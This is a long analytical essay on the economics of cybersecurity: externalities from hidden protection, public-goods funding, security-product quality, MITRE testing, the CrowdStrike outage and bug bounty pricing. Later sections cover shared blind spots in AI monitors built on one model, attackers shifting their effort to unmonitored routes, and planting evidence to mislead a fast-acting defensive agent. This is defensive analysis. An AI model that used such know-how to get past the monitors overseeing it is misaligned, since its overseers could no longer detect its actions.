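*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) used LoJack's gradual expansion to measure this effect. The company needed agreements with local police, so it entered one market at a time, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt followed 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and collected data on local economies, policing and age groups, according to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study.

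NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that every three LoJack tracking devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and made arrests three times as often. The signals also led police to "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart for resale, and they broke up 53 of these in Los Angeles alone.

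A few trackers can threaten a large criminal business. According to the slides, only about 2% of cars had LoJack five years after it arrived in an area. At that rate, a chop shop that takes in 100 stolen cars a year at random has an 87% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker.

People who bought LoJack received less than a tenth of its total benefit. It made their cars easier to recover but no less likely to be stolen than their neighbors' cars. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more LoJack was 15 times the cost. They concluded that the market supplied far too few, and that insurers' discounts were much too small to correct the shortfall.

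LoJack did not choose its cities at random. The slides show that cities with the device had 18 car thefts per 1,000 residents, compared with 12 across the whole sample. Theft might have fallen in some of these cities anyway, so Boston's 50% drop in car theft doesn't measure LoJack's effect alone. But other crimes barely changed when the device arrived, which makes a general improvement in policing a less likely explanation.

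In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in four states, and instead of keeping this secret, its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%. This prevented about 119 thefts a year, but thefts of the same models rose by about 22 in states without LoJack. Thieves who wanted parts for a particular Ford apparently went to those states to get them.

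So visible protection diverted some crime but prevented much more, though the exact share diverted is uncertain. Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, concluded that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of those LoJack prevented, whereas the published estimate was 18%.

In computer security, two-factor authentication resembles the visible lock. Hidden monitoring and decoy servers resemble LoJack, since an intruder can't tell which networks have them. They probably deter less than LoJack, because a car thief caught through a tracker may go to jail, while a criminal working from a country that won't extradite may lose only a few hours of work. Hidden monitoring protects others mainly if the company that catches an intruder tells them how the attack worked.

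### The weakest, the total and the best effort

How much damage free riding does depends on how organizations' efforts combine. In 2004, the economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases, in which protection depends on the smallest effort anyone makes, the sum of all efforts, or the largest single effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) applies these cases to cybercrime.

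| Protection depends on | Example with AI | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The best effort | Finding one flaw in Linux and writing the patch | Everyone waits for someone else to do it |
| The total effort | Searching a huge program for all its flaws, or reporting new attacks | Those with most at stake do the work and others contribute little |
| The weakest effort | Installing the patch on every computer in a shared network | One careless member undoes the others' work |

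Cheaper AI helps most in the best-effort case. Suppose searching a program for a serious flaw costs $100,000 and would save each of 50 companies $30,000. No company will pay for the search alone, although together they would save $1.5 million. If AI cuts the price to $20,000, any one of them would gain by buying the search, and the other 49 would benefit too. Each may still delay, hoping that another will pay. A company with $150,000 at stake would have bought the search even at $100,000, which is one reason large technology companies find many flaws in software that everyone uses.

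Lower prices help less when the outcome depends on the weakest effort. If each of 50 connected companies has a 98% chance of installing a patch in time, the chance that all of them do is about 36%. Varian showed that such networks become less reliable as they add members. The slowest company may be a clinic that lacks staff rather than AI, and its patch won't get installed because the other 49 spend more on their own defense. Money for defense would do more good at that clinic than anywhere else in the network.

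Organizations can sometimes avoid the weakest-link problem by changing their systems. If one employee's mistake can let an intruder into everything, a company is only as safe as its most careless employee. Garg and Dev point to zero trust, in which a system verifies each user before granting access to any resource. An employee's mistake then gets an intruder past only one of several layers of defense.

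Criminals have coordination problems too. A ransomware gang may buy scam emails from one supplier and malicious software from another, and hire a third to deal with victims. If any of them fails, the attack fails. Garg and Dev expect AI to let gangs do more of this work themselves, which would make their operations more reliable. Their article has no data to test this prediction.

### Who shares the warnings

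Reports of attacks are mostly a total-effort good, since a pattern may become visible only after several victims describe their attacks. Bono argues that companies spend too much on private defense and too little on pooling such reports. Attackers choose the target with the highest expected payoff, so private protection partly pushes them toward other companies. A shared warning helps everyone who receives it, but the company that sends it gets only a small part of the benefit.

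Bono does not derive this conclusion from his model, which has only one defender. His claim about overspending extends the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues. He supports the claim about sharing with the standard theory of public goods and an analogy to his results for a single company's attack surfaces. Bono has worked as an economist at Microsoft, which sells a large security platform of the kind his argument favors. This makes independent evidence more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the argument.

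Research on ordinary crime provides some support. Cook and MacDonald observe that police would solve few crimes if citizens didn't report them. Reporting takes time and usually brings no reward, and they conclude that people do too little of it. A company that reports a breach has to pay someone to investigate it and to remove customers' private data from the report. It may also have to admit an embarrassing mistake to its rivals.

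Several industries have created organizations to make reporting attacks easier and safer. In the United States, banks, hospitals and power companies have information sharing and analysis centers, which collect members' reports and can pass them on without naming the victim. But members can still read everyone else's warnings and send few of their own, and a small clinic may have nobody available to act on a warning.

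A center's success would be better measured by how often a warning from one member stops the same attack at another than by how many warnings it sends. The number of warnings is a poor measure for the same reason that the number of flaws found is. Bono gives no figures on how often warnings stop attacks, so his argument doesn't show how far actual sharing falls short.

Large security platforms solve part of the problem as a paid service. A vendor that monitors 10,000 customers can notice an attack on one and block it for the rest. Customers contribute their data automatically when they buy the service, and the vendor makes money by using that data well. This is a success for markets, because customers would struggle to organize such a system themselves.

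Competition among vendors can delay the recognition of new attacks. Suppose a vendor recognizes a new kind of attack after seeing it three times. If one vendor protects every company, it recognizes the attack after the third victim. If ten vendors have equal shares and the attacks fall evenly among their customers, none of them sees a third case until the 21st attack. Competing vendors may build better products, but they would have to share their attack data to have as much of it as a monopoly would. Each has a commercial reason not to, since its data helps it win customers.

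Better pooling might also change how attackers behave. Bono argues that if a defender connects signals across its systems well enough, attackers will abandon complex operations, which leave more traces, for simpler and less powerful ones. He expects determined attackers, such as a state trying to get into a power company, to change their methods and keep trying.

### Shared models and shared failures

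A platform that monitors attacks on all its customers can also expose them all to the same fault. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, model this danger in finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their analysis, many institutions use agents built on the same AI model, so a flaw in it affects them all.

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure by their AI agents. If the banks use unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail at once is practically zero. If they use the same model, and the risk comes from a single fault that would disable every bank, that chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases. But a financial system can absorb one failed bank much more easily than ten, so the total damage is likely to be greater when the banks share a model.

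Nagaraj and Lee find that institutions in such a network spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far a failure would spread. They recommend limiting shared dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the common risk. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action, which might be weaker for a bank that could delay large payments for an hour. Their numbers are illustrative and don't measure the shortfall at real banks.

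Companies also create danger through the AI they deploy for other purposes. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on securing it. More capable AI earns the firm more, but firms often give it wider access to data and systems, so an intruder who takes it over can do more damage. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)x − x²/2 − λθx²/(x + d) − d

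Here x is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is how capable the AI is, and μ is how ready the firm is to use it. The severity of a breach is λ, and d is security spending. The first two terms are the gains from AI, the third is the expected loss from a breach, and the last is the cost of security. Provided that some security spending is worthwhile, the most profitable level of deployment is

x = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

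The table sets μ = 5 and λ = 4. Its last column adds damage to outsiders equal to a quarter of the firm's own loss.

| AI capability (θ) | Deployment that suits the firm | Best deployment counting outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Better AI at first leads the firm to deploy less of it, because the extra danger outweighs the extra earnings. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. At every level in the table, the firm still deploys more AI than would be best for everyone, because it ignores outsiders' losses. A hospital could therefore buy good defensive AI but become more dangerous to its patients by giving a scheduling agent access to all their records.

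Defensive AI has the same problem. An agent with authority to change every server can install patches quickly, but it is also a valuable target. Choi proposes giving each system only the access it needs, so that greater capability no longer brings greater exposure. But Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The paradox assumes that more capable agents receive wider access, which the survey doesn't show.

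### Paying for defenses that everyone can use

Defenses that are public goods have to come from donors, governments or companies with a special reason to supply them. Buterin wants to fund such work without a central planner deciding what to pay for, and he discusses three ways to do it.

Quadratic funding uses a pool of money to increase small donations, giving more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. In its basic form, a project receives

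(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, it receives only that $100. The rule treats many small gifts as evidence that a project benefits many people.

But people donate to projects they have heard of. Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest, in which developers spend much of their time campaigning, while obscure components that other programs rely on get nothing. Many important security tools are similarly obscure, and unpaid volunteers maintain some of them. The formula also rewards anyone who can pose as 100 donors.

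Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful. Optimism, a blockchain project, asks a small group of experts to choose the recipients, so popularity helps applicants less, but knowing the experts personally helps them more. Developers also have to support themselves until the reward arrives, and a possible reward next year may not be enough for a volunteer who needs six months to repair an old encryption library.

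Buterin's own proposal, deep funding, tries to direct money to the obscure components. Jurors compare two projects and say which contributed more to a third, and by how much, rather than estimating a project's value to humanity. Buterin prefers these narrow questions because people are bad at judging scale. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

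Jurors can't compare every pair, so competing AI models fill in the missing answers. The system gives most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' judgments. If a hospital program depends on an encryption library, the library gets part of the credit for the program, even if no donor has heard of it. Jurors might still overlook a component whose only achievement is preventing problems.

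All three are methods for dividing money, but someone still has to provide it. A bank that benefits from a safer encryption library can leave others to donate, just as it can leave them to search for flaws. Buterin hopes that cryptocurrency communities will test these methods and prepare them for wider use.

Eli Dourado is more optimistic about voluntary supply. In a short talk, *The political economy of d/acc* (2024), he argued that economic history is full of privately provided public goods, and that people who want to reduce AI risks without central control should study how earlier societies provided them. He is right that markets can supply such goods, but they don't always supply enough. Private buyers of LoJack cut car theft for everyone around them, yet by Ayres and Levitt's estimate they bought far too few devices.

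The computer security cases suggest that voluntary supply works when a firm gains enough from a search to pay for it. Theori could look for flaws in Linux without charging Linux users because a discovery like Copy Fail advertises the scanning tool it sells. A large company may pay for a search because its own losses would exceed the price. Ford's agreement in Mexico suggests another method, in which a manufacturer includes protection in every unit of a product so that customers don't have to decide whether to buy it. A software company could do the same by searching its code with AI before each release.

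These motives are weaker when the work is slow, local and unlikely to attract attention. A company that helps keep a clinic's computers up to date gets little publicity and protects few of its own systems. OpenAI's program for essential services provides some help of this kind, but clinics need to install patches every month, and a company can end such a program when its priorities change.

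## Whether buyers can tell good security products from bad

A hospital with $216,000 to spend on security still has to decide what to buy. Premise 4 of the market argument is that buyers reward defenses that work, but they can do this only if they can tell which defenses work.

### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. The same can happen with security products when a buyer, such as a clinic, cannot tell good ones from bad.

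| | Effective product | Ineffective product |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value to a clinic | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly cost to the vendor | $7,000 | $1,000 |

If clinics could tell the products apart, the effective one would sell for between $7,000 and $10,000, and both sides would gain. But if half the products are effective and clinics don't know which half, a clinic will pay no more than the average value, $6,000. At that price, vendors of effective products lose $1,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once clinics realize that only ineffective products remain, the price falls to $2,000 or less, and even a clinic willing to pay $9,000 for effective protection can't find it.

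The market could avoid this collapse if at least 62.5% of the products were effective, because the average product would then be worth at least $7,000 and the good vendor could survive. At a price of $7,000, though, the good vendor would make no profit while the bad one would make $6,000 per sale, so new companies would have a strong reason to copy the bad one.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used Akerlof's theory to explain why bad security products beat good ones even in fairly competitive markets. He added that the people who choose a product are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. Managers often buy from a big-name supplier even when they know the product is second-rate, because that choice is least likely to get them fired.

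*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after several wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net examined the stick and found that it neither erased nor encrypted the data. Schneier, an expert on encryption, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick he had received was any better. He also recalled that more than 100 firewall products had once competed, and that the winners were the easiest to set up and use rather than the most secure.

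One of Schneier's readers objected that a used-car seller makes a single sale, whereas a software company wants customers to buy the next version too, so a company that sells lemons should lose its reputation and its customers. This does happen when customers find out, and Secustick seems to have disappeared from sale after the review. But Secustick was a simple product with an obvious fault. A firewall takes much longer to test, and the vendor may release a new version before a reviewer has finished.

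### Why a quiet year proves little

A hospital that goes a year without a breach may have good defenses, or nobody may have attacked it. Suppose a product cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 2.5% if it works, and does nothing if it doesn't. A hospital that starts out 50% confident that the product works should be only 50.6% confident after a year without a breach, and 56% after ten such years. A breach in the first year would be stronger evidence, lowering its confidence to 33%, but would come too late to help the hospital prevent that breach.

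Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compares security products to burglar alarms. The owner can check that an alarm beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. If buyers knew how well a product worked, they could easily calculate what to pay for it. Where a breach has probability p and costs C, the benefit is

C × p × (S + s − S × s)

where S is the fraction by which the product cuts the cost of a breach, and s is the fraction by which it cuts the probability. A product that cuts the cost by 20% and the probability by 50% removes 60% of the expected loss. Buyers rarely make this calculation because nobody can tell them S or s. Attackers also look for gaps in whatever defense they meet, so even an accurate figure may not last.

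Grigg argues that Akerlof's theory doesn't fit security because sellers don't know how good their products are either. Unlike a car dealer, who can test a car by driving it, a security vendor can't test a product against next year's attacks. In Grigg's view, buyers and sellers who both lack information settle on "best practices", a common set of purchases that protects them from blame more reliably than from intruders.

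Anderson and Grigg are probably each right about different products. Secustick's maker could easily have known that its stick had no encryption, but the maker of an intrusion detector can't know how well it will detect a new kind of attack. A rule requiring vendors to disclose what they know would therefore have exposed Secustick, whereas someone would first have to test the intrusion detector to find out how well it works.

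### How buyers choose

The most detailed study of buyers is Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020). Joseph Hubback, who wrote it, interviewed more than 100 people in confidence between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers, who run security at large organizations, and the rest included vendors, regulators and testers. Ninety percent said that security technology doesn't work as well as it should. When Hubback asked how their organizations judged whether a product worked, nobody could cite a common definition, and many said they had never thought about it.

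Several findings fit Grigg's account of buyers protecting themselves from blame. Many security chiefs said they stuck with well-known brands regardless of how well the technology worked. A bank's security chief said that "regulators will be satisfied if you buy the industry standard products". Only about 20% of security chiefs mentioned penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and only a couple spent significant amounts on it, such as more than $10,000 per test.

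Vendors spend heavily on persuading buyers. Debate Security quotes an analysis of six of the largest specialist security companies, which spent 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2016–17. Microsoft spent 17%. Buyers would need less persuading if they could easily recognize quality, but high spending doesn't prove that the products are bad, since a good new product also needs publicity in a crowded market.

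The study has weaknesses. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, and the interviewees weren't a random sample. After asking open questions, Hubback proposed the economic explanation himself, and every interviewee who saw a problem with the technology agreed with his explanation. His interviews are good evidence that buyers feel unable to judge quality, but he didn't measure whether any product worked, so they are weaker evidence that the products are poor.

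Total spending can't settle that question either. According to Debate Security, security spending rose 58% in five years while breaches rose 67%. The products may have failed, or they may have prevented a larger increase in breaches.

### What independent tests measure

About two-thirds of Hubback's interviewees wanted independent, transparent testing. Anderson had warned in 2001 that the result of testing depends on who pays for it. When the US government tested products it planned to use itself, it had reason to be strict. European governments then let vendors choose and pay their own evaluators, which encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient one. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, adopted the same arrangement. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over its evaluations and found none of the results satisfactory.

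MITRE, a US nonprofit, has run the best-known tests of intrusion detectors since 2018. Vendors install their products on a test network, where MITRE's staff imitate the methods of a real group of attackers. Most of the products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors individual computers for signs of an intruder. MITRE records whether each product detected each step of the attack, and whether it flagged the step as malicious or only logged it. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank vendors.

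MITRE doesn't rank the products it tests, so vendors can choose how to count their results. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike, one of the largest EDR vendors, claimed to have covered 100% of the attack's 20 steps. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that those steps contained 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product detected 152 of these and raised an alert for 64, so the same performance can count as 100%, 87% or 37%. A year after the 2022 round, according to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% by counting steps their products had detected without raising an alert.

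MITRE made its 2025 round more realistic by adding cloud systems, devices without security software, and a test in which all the activity was harmless. Sophos advertised that it detected 100% of the smaller steps in one scenario. But Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Sophos was one of three vendors that blocked harmless activity, and that its product generated hundreds of alerts while some rivals' products generated a handful. The console may hide many of the minor alerts from users, but a hospital with two technicians would still care about the number of alerts at least as much as the detection score.

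As MITRE's test got harder, some of the biggest vendors left. Thirty companies took part in 2022, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on developing their products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Microsoft had used its previous result in advertising only six months before it withdrew. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said taking part requires a lot of staff time and conceded that his team may have made the test too hard.

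Vendors can also choose a test with less risk of embarrassment. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) lists nine certified products, including one from Palo Alto Networks. The laboratory names only the products that pass, so buyers can't tell whether an unlisted product failed or never entered. Other vendors test their own products. VectorCertain's *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* (2026) claims that the company's product blocked every attack in 14,208 tests modeled on MITRE's. VectorCertain was not one of the 11 companies in MITRE's round.

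Laboratory scores for blocking malicious software are of limited use to buyers because the best products score almost the same. Elastic (2026) advertises that it blocked 399 of 400 threats in an AV-Comparatives test, the same score as two other vendors. With one miss in 400, the true miss rate for threats of that kind could plausibly be from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70. Criminals can also buy the product and adjust their software until it gets through, so the miss rate against a determined attacker may be much higher.

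Grigg borrows a standard from the economist Michael Spence, who studied why employers value degrees. A signal separates good candidates from bad only if the good ones can earn it more easily. A vendor's own test fails this standard because a bad vendor can run one just as easily as a good one. MITRE's test comes closer, since a vendor whose product detects nothing can't fake a log of the attack. But vendors can still tune their products for the test. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, warning that vendors who claim 100% may have used settings that are unrealistic in ordinary use.

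Testing can still improve products. MITRE began recording the number of alerts in 2024, and the following year several vendors combined related alerts into a few cases. Forrester sees this as part of a wider trend, so the test may not have caused it. But buyers had long complained about getting too many alerts, and they can use a published count to see whether a vendor is making progress.

### Testing AI security products

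Buyers of defensive AI face a more crowded and less familiar market. The newsletter softwareanalyst (2026) reports in *AI SOC Technoscope Series* that trackers count close to 140 vendors of AI for security operations, 18 of which it evaluated. Their products sort alerts, investigate suspicious events and sometimes act on their own, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network.

An AI agent can be good at sorting alerts and still be dangerous when it acts on them. Suppose a hospital gets 200 alerts a day, of which two are real, and an agent judges 94% of them correctly. It will mistake about 12 harmless events for attacks every day. If a person reviews its findings, each mistake takes up a few minutes. If the agent can disconnect machines, it may take 12 healthy ones offline, perhaps including a scanner during an examination.

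*OpenSec* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to an incident when attackers have planted misleading evidence. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker could spread to other machines, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. A buyer can't choose between them using a single accuracy score. The faster agent is better if most alarms are real, but an attacker who knows it acts quickly could plant evidence to make it disconnect healthy machines.

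A good sales demonstration may also reveal little about performance. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a test in which 11 advanced models searched real Windows logs for attacks. None met the passing standard of finding more than half of the malicious activity in every category, although such models can explain the same attack techniques fluently. Simbian, which ran the test, sells a security platform, so it benefits from showing that a model alone isn't enough. Newer models would probably do better, but a demonstration still mainly shows buyers how fluently a model explains attacks.

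*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) identifies three basic kinds of weakness in current tests of AI security agents. Because "the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure", it urges researchers to treat them as skeptically as any other security claim.

AI might also make products much easier to test, because a buyer can now run an AI attacker many times. Grigg doubted that anyone could learn much by hiring a burglar, since one burglar's failure is little evidence of how the next would do. The AI Security Institute reported a cost of $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 30 trial attacks on each of two competing products would cost about $10,000. If one product stopped 27 attacks and the other stopped 18, the difference would probably not be due to luck.

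A group of hospitals could share the cost of testing a security product by having an AI model attack a realistic copy of their network. This would be the closest thing yet to a test drive. The hospitals would need permission to use a capable model and someone to build the copy. The results would apply only to attackers who behave like that model, so the hospitals would have to repeat the test as new models appeared. Vendors would also have to allow the test, and the hospitals could insist on that before signing a contract.

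### Why spam filters improved

Spam filtering shows that a security market can work well. Email users see a filter's mistakes every day, as unwanted messages in the inbox or wanted ones in the spam folder. For someone who receives 40 spam messages a day, a filter that misses 5% lets through 14 a week, and one that misses 1% lets through about three. The user can tell the difference within days, without understanding how either filter works.

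A large email provider sees attacks on all its users, so when some of them mark a message as spam, it can block that message for everyone else. A company dissatisfied with its spam filter can switch to another without changing its email addresses. Filter makers therefore have good information about their own performance and a strong reason to improve it. AI defense products share only some of these features.

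| | Spam filter | AI that finds flaws in code | AI that watches for intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers see how well it works? | Yes, every day | They can check the flaws it reports, but not count those it missed | They see false alarms, but a missed intruder may stay hidden for months |
| Does the vendor learn from all its customers? | Yes | Partly, when different customers' code has similar flaws | Yes, if customers share their data |
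| Can customers switch easily? | Usually | Yes, and they can run two products on the same code | Often not, because it runs on every machine |

Competition should therefore work better for code scanners than for intrusion detectors. A company can run two scanners on the same program and compare the confirmed flaws each one finds. It can also plant a few flaws to see which scanner finds them. Switching intrusion detectors is riskier than switching scanners. Some of Hubback's interviewees had inherited security products they didn't understand and were afraid to remove in case something else stopped working.

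Even email defense loses its main advantage when the attack is well disguised. Users notice an advertisement for fake pills but may miss a forged invoice that looks exactly like a real supplier's. If nobody reports the invoice, the provider learns nothing from it and the customer keeps believing the filter works.

### Large vendors and shared failures

Measured by sales, the security market as a whole is not very concentrated. The six companies in the marketing analysis had combined revenue of $9.8 billion, about 11% of the roughly $90 billion that the world spent on security in 2017. That share excludes Microsoft and other general technology companies, and individual product markets may be more concentrated. Anderson also explained that software markets tend toward a few dominant firms because the first copy is expensive to develop, further copies cost almost nothing, and customers find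 it expensive to switch.

AI may strengthen that tendency, because a vendor that monitors more customers sees more attacks. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects that the most effective AI defenses may have to be centralized in a few AI companies and platforms. He warns that this would make already powerful companies more powerful. Most other countries would also have to rely on American or Chinese firms to protect their essential services.

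A dominant vendor can fix a problem for everyone at once. In the early 2000s, worms spread rapidly because nearly all computers had the same flaws, many of them in Microsoft's software. Customers and governments pressed Microsoft to improve, and 8,500 employees stopped adding features to Windows for two months while the company retrained them in secure design. Healey credits the resulting changes with reducing vulnerability across the whole system. Buyers demanded security in that case, and perhaps rewarded it, but only after years of visible damage.

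A dominant vendor's mistake can also disable many customers' computers at once. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. A new detection rule required 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but affected computers kept crashing when they restarted, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

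Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was far greater than that share suggests. The insurer Parametrix estimated that, excluding Microsoft, the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

CrowdStrike's customers could not have foreseen the harm from its faulty update by comparing detection scores. Debate Security divides a product's effectiveness into its ability to stop attacks, how practical it is to use, how well its maker built it, and how far the maker and its suppliers can be trusted. MITRE's tests mostly measure the ability to stop attacks, but the flaw that hurt CrowdStrike's customers was in how the company built and checked its update.

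If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. It later adopted staged releases, but these make customers outside the first group wait longer for new protection. Even a short delay could matter in a fast outbreak. According to Healey, the SQL Slammer worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes in January 2003.

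AI monitors built on one model can also share a blind spot, which is harder to notice than a crash. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically why adding more of them doesn't solve the problem. If N equally good monitors each have an error of variance σ², and the correlation between any two monitors' errors is r, the variance of their average is

σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

The table sets σ² to 1.

| Number of monitors | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.3) |
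|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

A hundred monitors are far more reliable than ten if their errors are unrelated, but the extra 90 barely help if the errors are partly shared. Buying from several vendors might not help either, because OpenAI lets competing security companies build products on its models. A hospital that pays for two brands could be getting two products with the same blind spot, and it can find out only if the vendors disclose which models they use.

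Nagaraj and Lee also argue that better detection can push attackers toward harm that nobody can detect in time or reverse. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that defenders can monitor and one that they can't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose both routes are equally rewarding at first, and quadrupling the effort on either one doubles the harm. The attacker initially splits its effort evenly. If better detection then cuts the return from the monitored route by 63%, the attacker puts 88% of its effort into the unmonitored route. Total harm falls by about 25%, but harm through the unmonitored route rises by about 33%.

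A bank in this position would catch more attacks and lose less on average, so its AI detection product would look like a success. But if the unmonitored route led to an irreversible transfer of customers' money, the bank would be more exposed to the loss it could least afford. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that defensive AI reduces this danger only when it helps with prevention, such as finding and removing an agent's unnecessary power to make large payments.

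Their result depends on the attacker's effort being fixed. A criminal gang that finds the monitored route unprofitable might attack a different bank or give up, and detection would then do more good than the model implies. They have no data on how real attackers divide their effort. Their advice is also hard to sell when buyers judge products by the attacks they catch, because a payment limit that makes an attack impossible never produces an alert.

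## The price of a flaw: bug bounties, exploit brokers and AI discovery

Premise 5 of the market argument is that defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. A market should work better for finding flaws than for intrusion detectors, because a buyer can check a reported flaw by trying it. But the software's maker has to compete with other buyers, some of whom want the flaw to stay unfixed.

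### The buyers

A software maker can offer a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The maker needs only enough information to write a patch. Exploit brokers buy flaws to resell. One early broker, iDefense, passed the flaws it bought to clients who wanted to protect themselves, while Zerodium specialized in supplying governments and corporations. Governments use exploits for spying, police work and testing their own defenses, while criminals use them to steal.

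Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for RAND, collected figures on what these buyers paid at the time.

| Buyer | What it bought | Price in 2017 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers, through bounty platforms | A report of a flaw | $300 to $650 on average |
| Governments and the brokers who supply them | A working exploit | Mostly $50,000 to $100,000, sometimes up to $300,000 |
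| Criminals | A working exploit | $30,000 to $50,000 for one that attacked Flash, then a common browser add-on |

These prices are too old to guide a seller today, and they come from a secretive trade. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's public list. Others said sellers often exaggerate to journalists to push prices up. The rows also aren't quite comparable, because the average bounty covers many minor flaws, while Apple's top reward was already $200,000.

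An exploit sells for more than a bug report partly because it takes more work. Ablon and Bogart estimated that finding a suitable flaw took an expert about a month, and the exploits they studied took a median of 22 days to build. At a salary of $150,000 plus overheads, the labor came to about $30,000. The seller may also have to keep the exploit working as the software changes. But Ablon and Bogart attributed most of the price to scarcity and to what the buyer can do with the exploit.

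An attacker can use an exploit immediately, but a software maker that buys a report benefits only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. If that is unlikely, the maker has reason to pay much less than an attacker would, even when an attack would do great damage.

Bounties don't always have to match brokers' prices, since people who report flaws to software makers rarely sell to governments as well. But they do have to be high enough to make the search worthwhile. There is little evidence on how researchers respond to higher payments, though Ablon and Bogart cite a study in which bounty hunters often moved from product to product looking for the fastest payout. This suggests that a maker that raises its bounty may draw some of them away from other software.

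### Whether fixing flaws makes anyone safer

Even a maker that buys every flaw on offer might not make its users safer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out in 2005 that disclosing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. If the finder had kept quiet, perhaps nobody would ever have found the flaw again. By his reasoning, disclosure reduces losses only if

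p × (S + A) > A

where p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, S is the damage attackers would do while the flaw was still secret, and A is the damage they do after its publication.

Suppose an attacker who found a flaw in a patient-record program would do $2 million in damage to hospitals and their patients. If the chance of that happening within a year is 5.7%, the expected benefit of fixing the flaw is $114,000 for that year. At 20%, it is $400,000. Now suppose that publishing the patch leads to attacks that do $150,000 in damage to hospitals that are slow to install it. Disclosure then produces a net loss of $36,000 at the lower rate and a net gain of $250,000 at the higher one.

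The formula also shows how damaging secret attacks have to be before disclosure is worthwhile:

| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw too | Damage from secret attacks needed, as a multiple of damage after publication |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16.5 |
| 12.7% | 6.9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |

Rescorla thought secret attacks were probably smaller than public ones, because few attackers know about the flaw and some observers estimated that such secrets leaked within about a month. If secret attacks do less damage in total, disclosure fails at every rate in the table.

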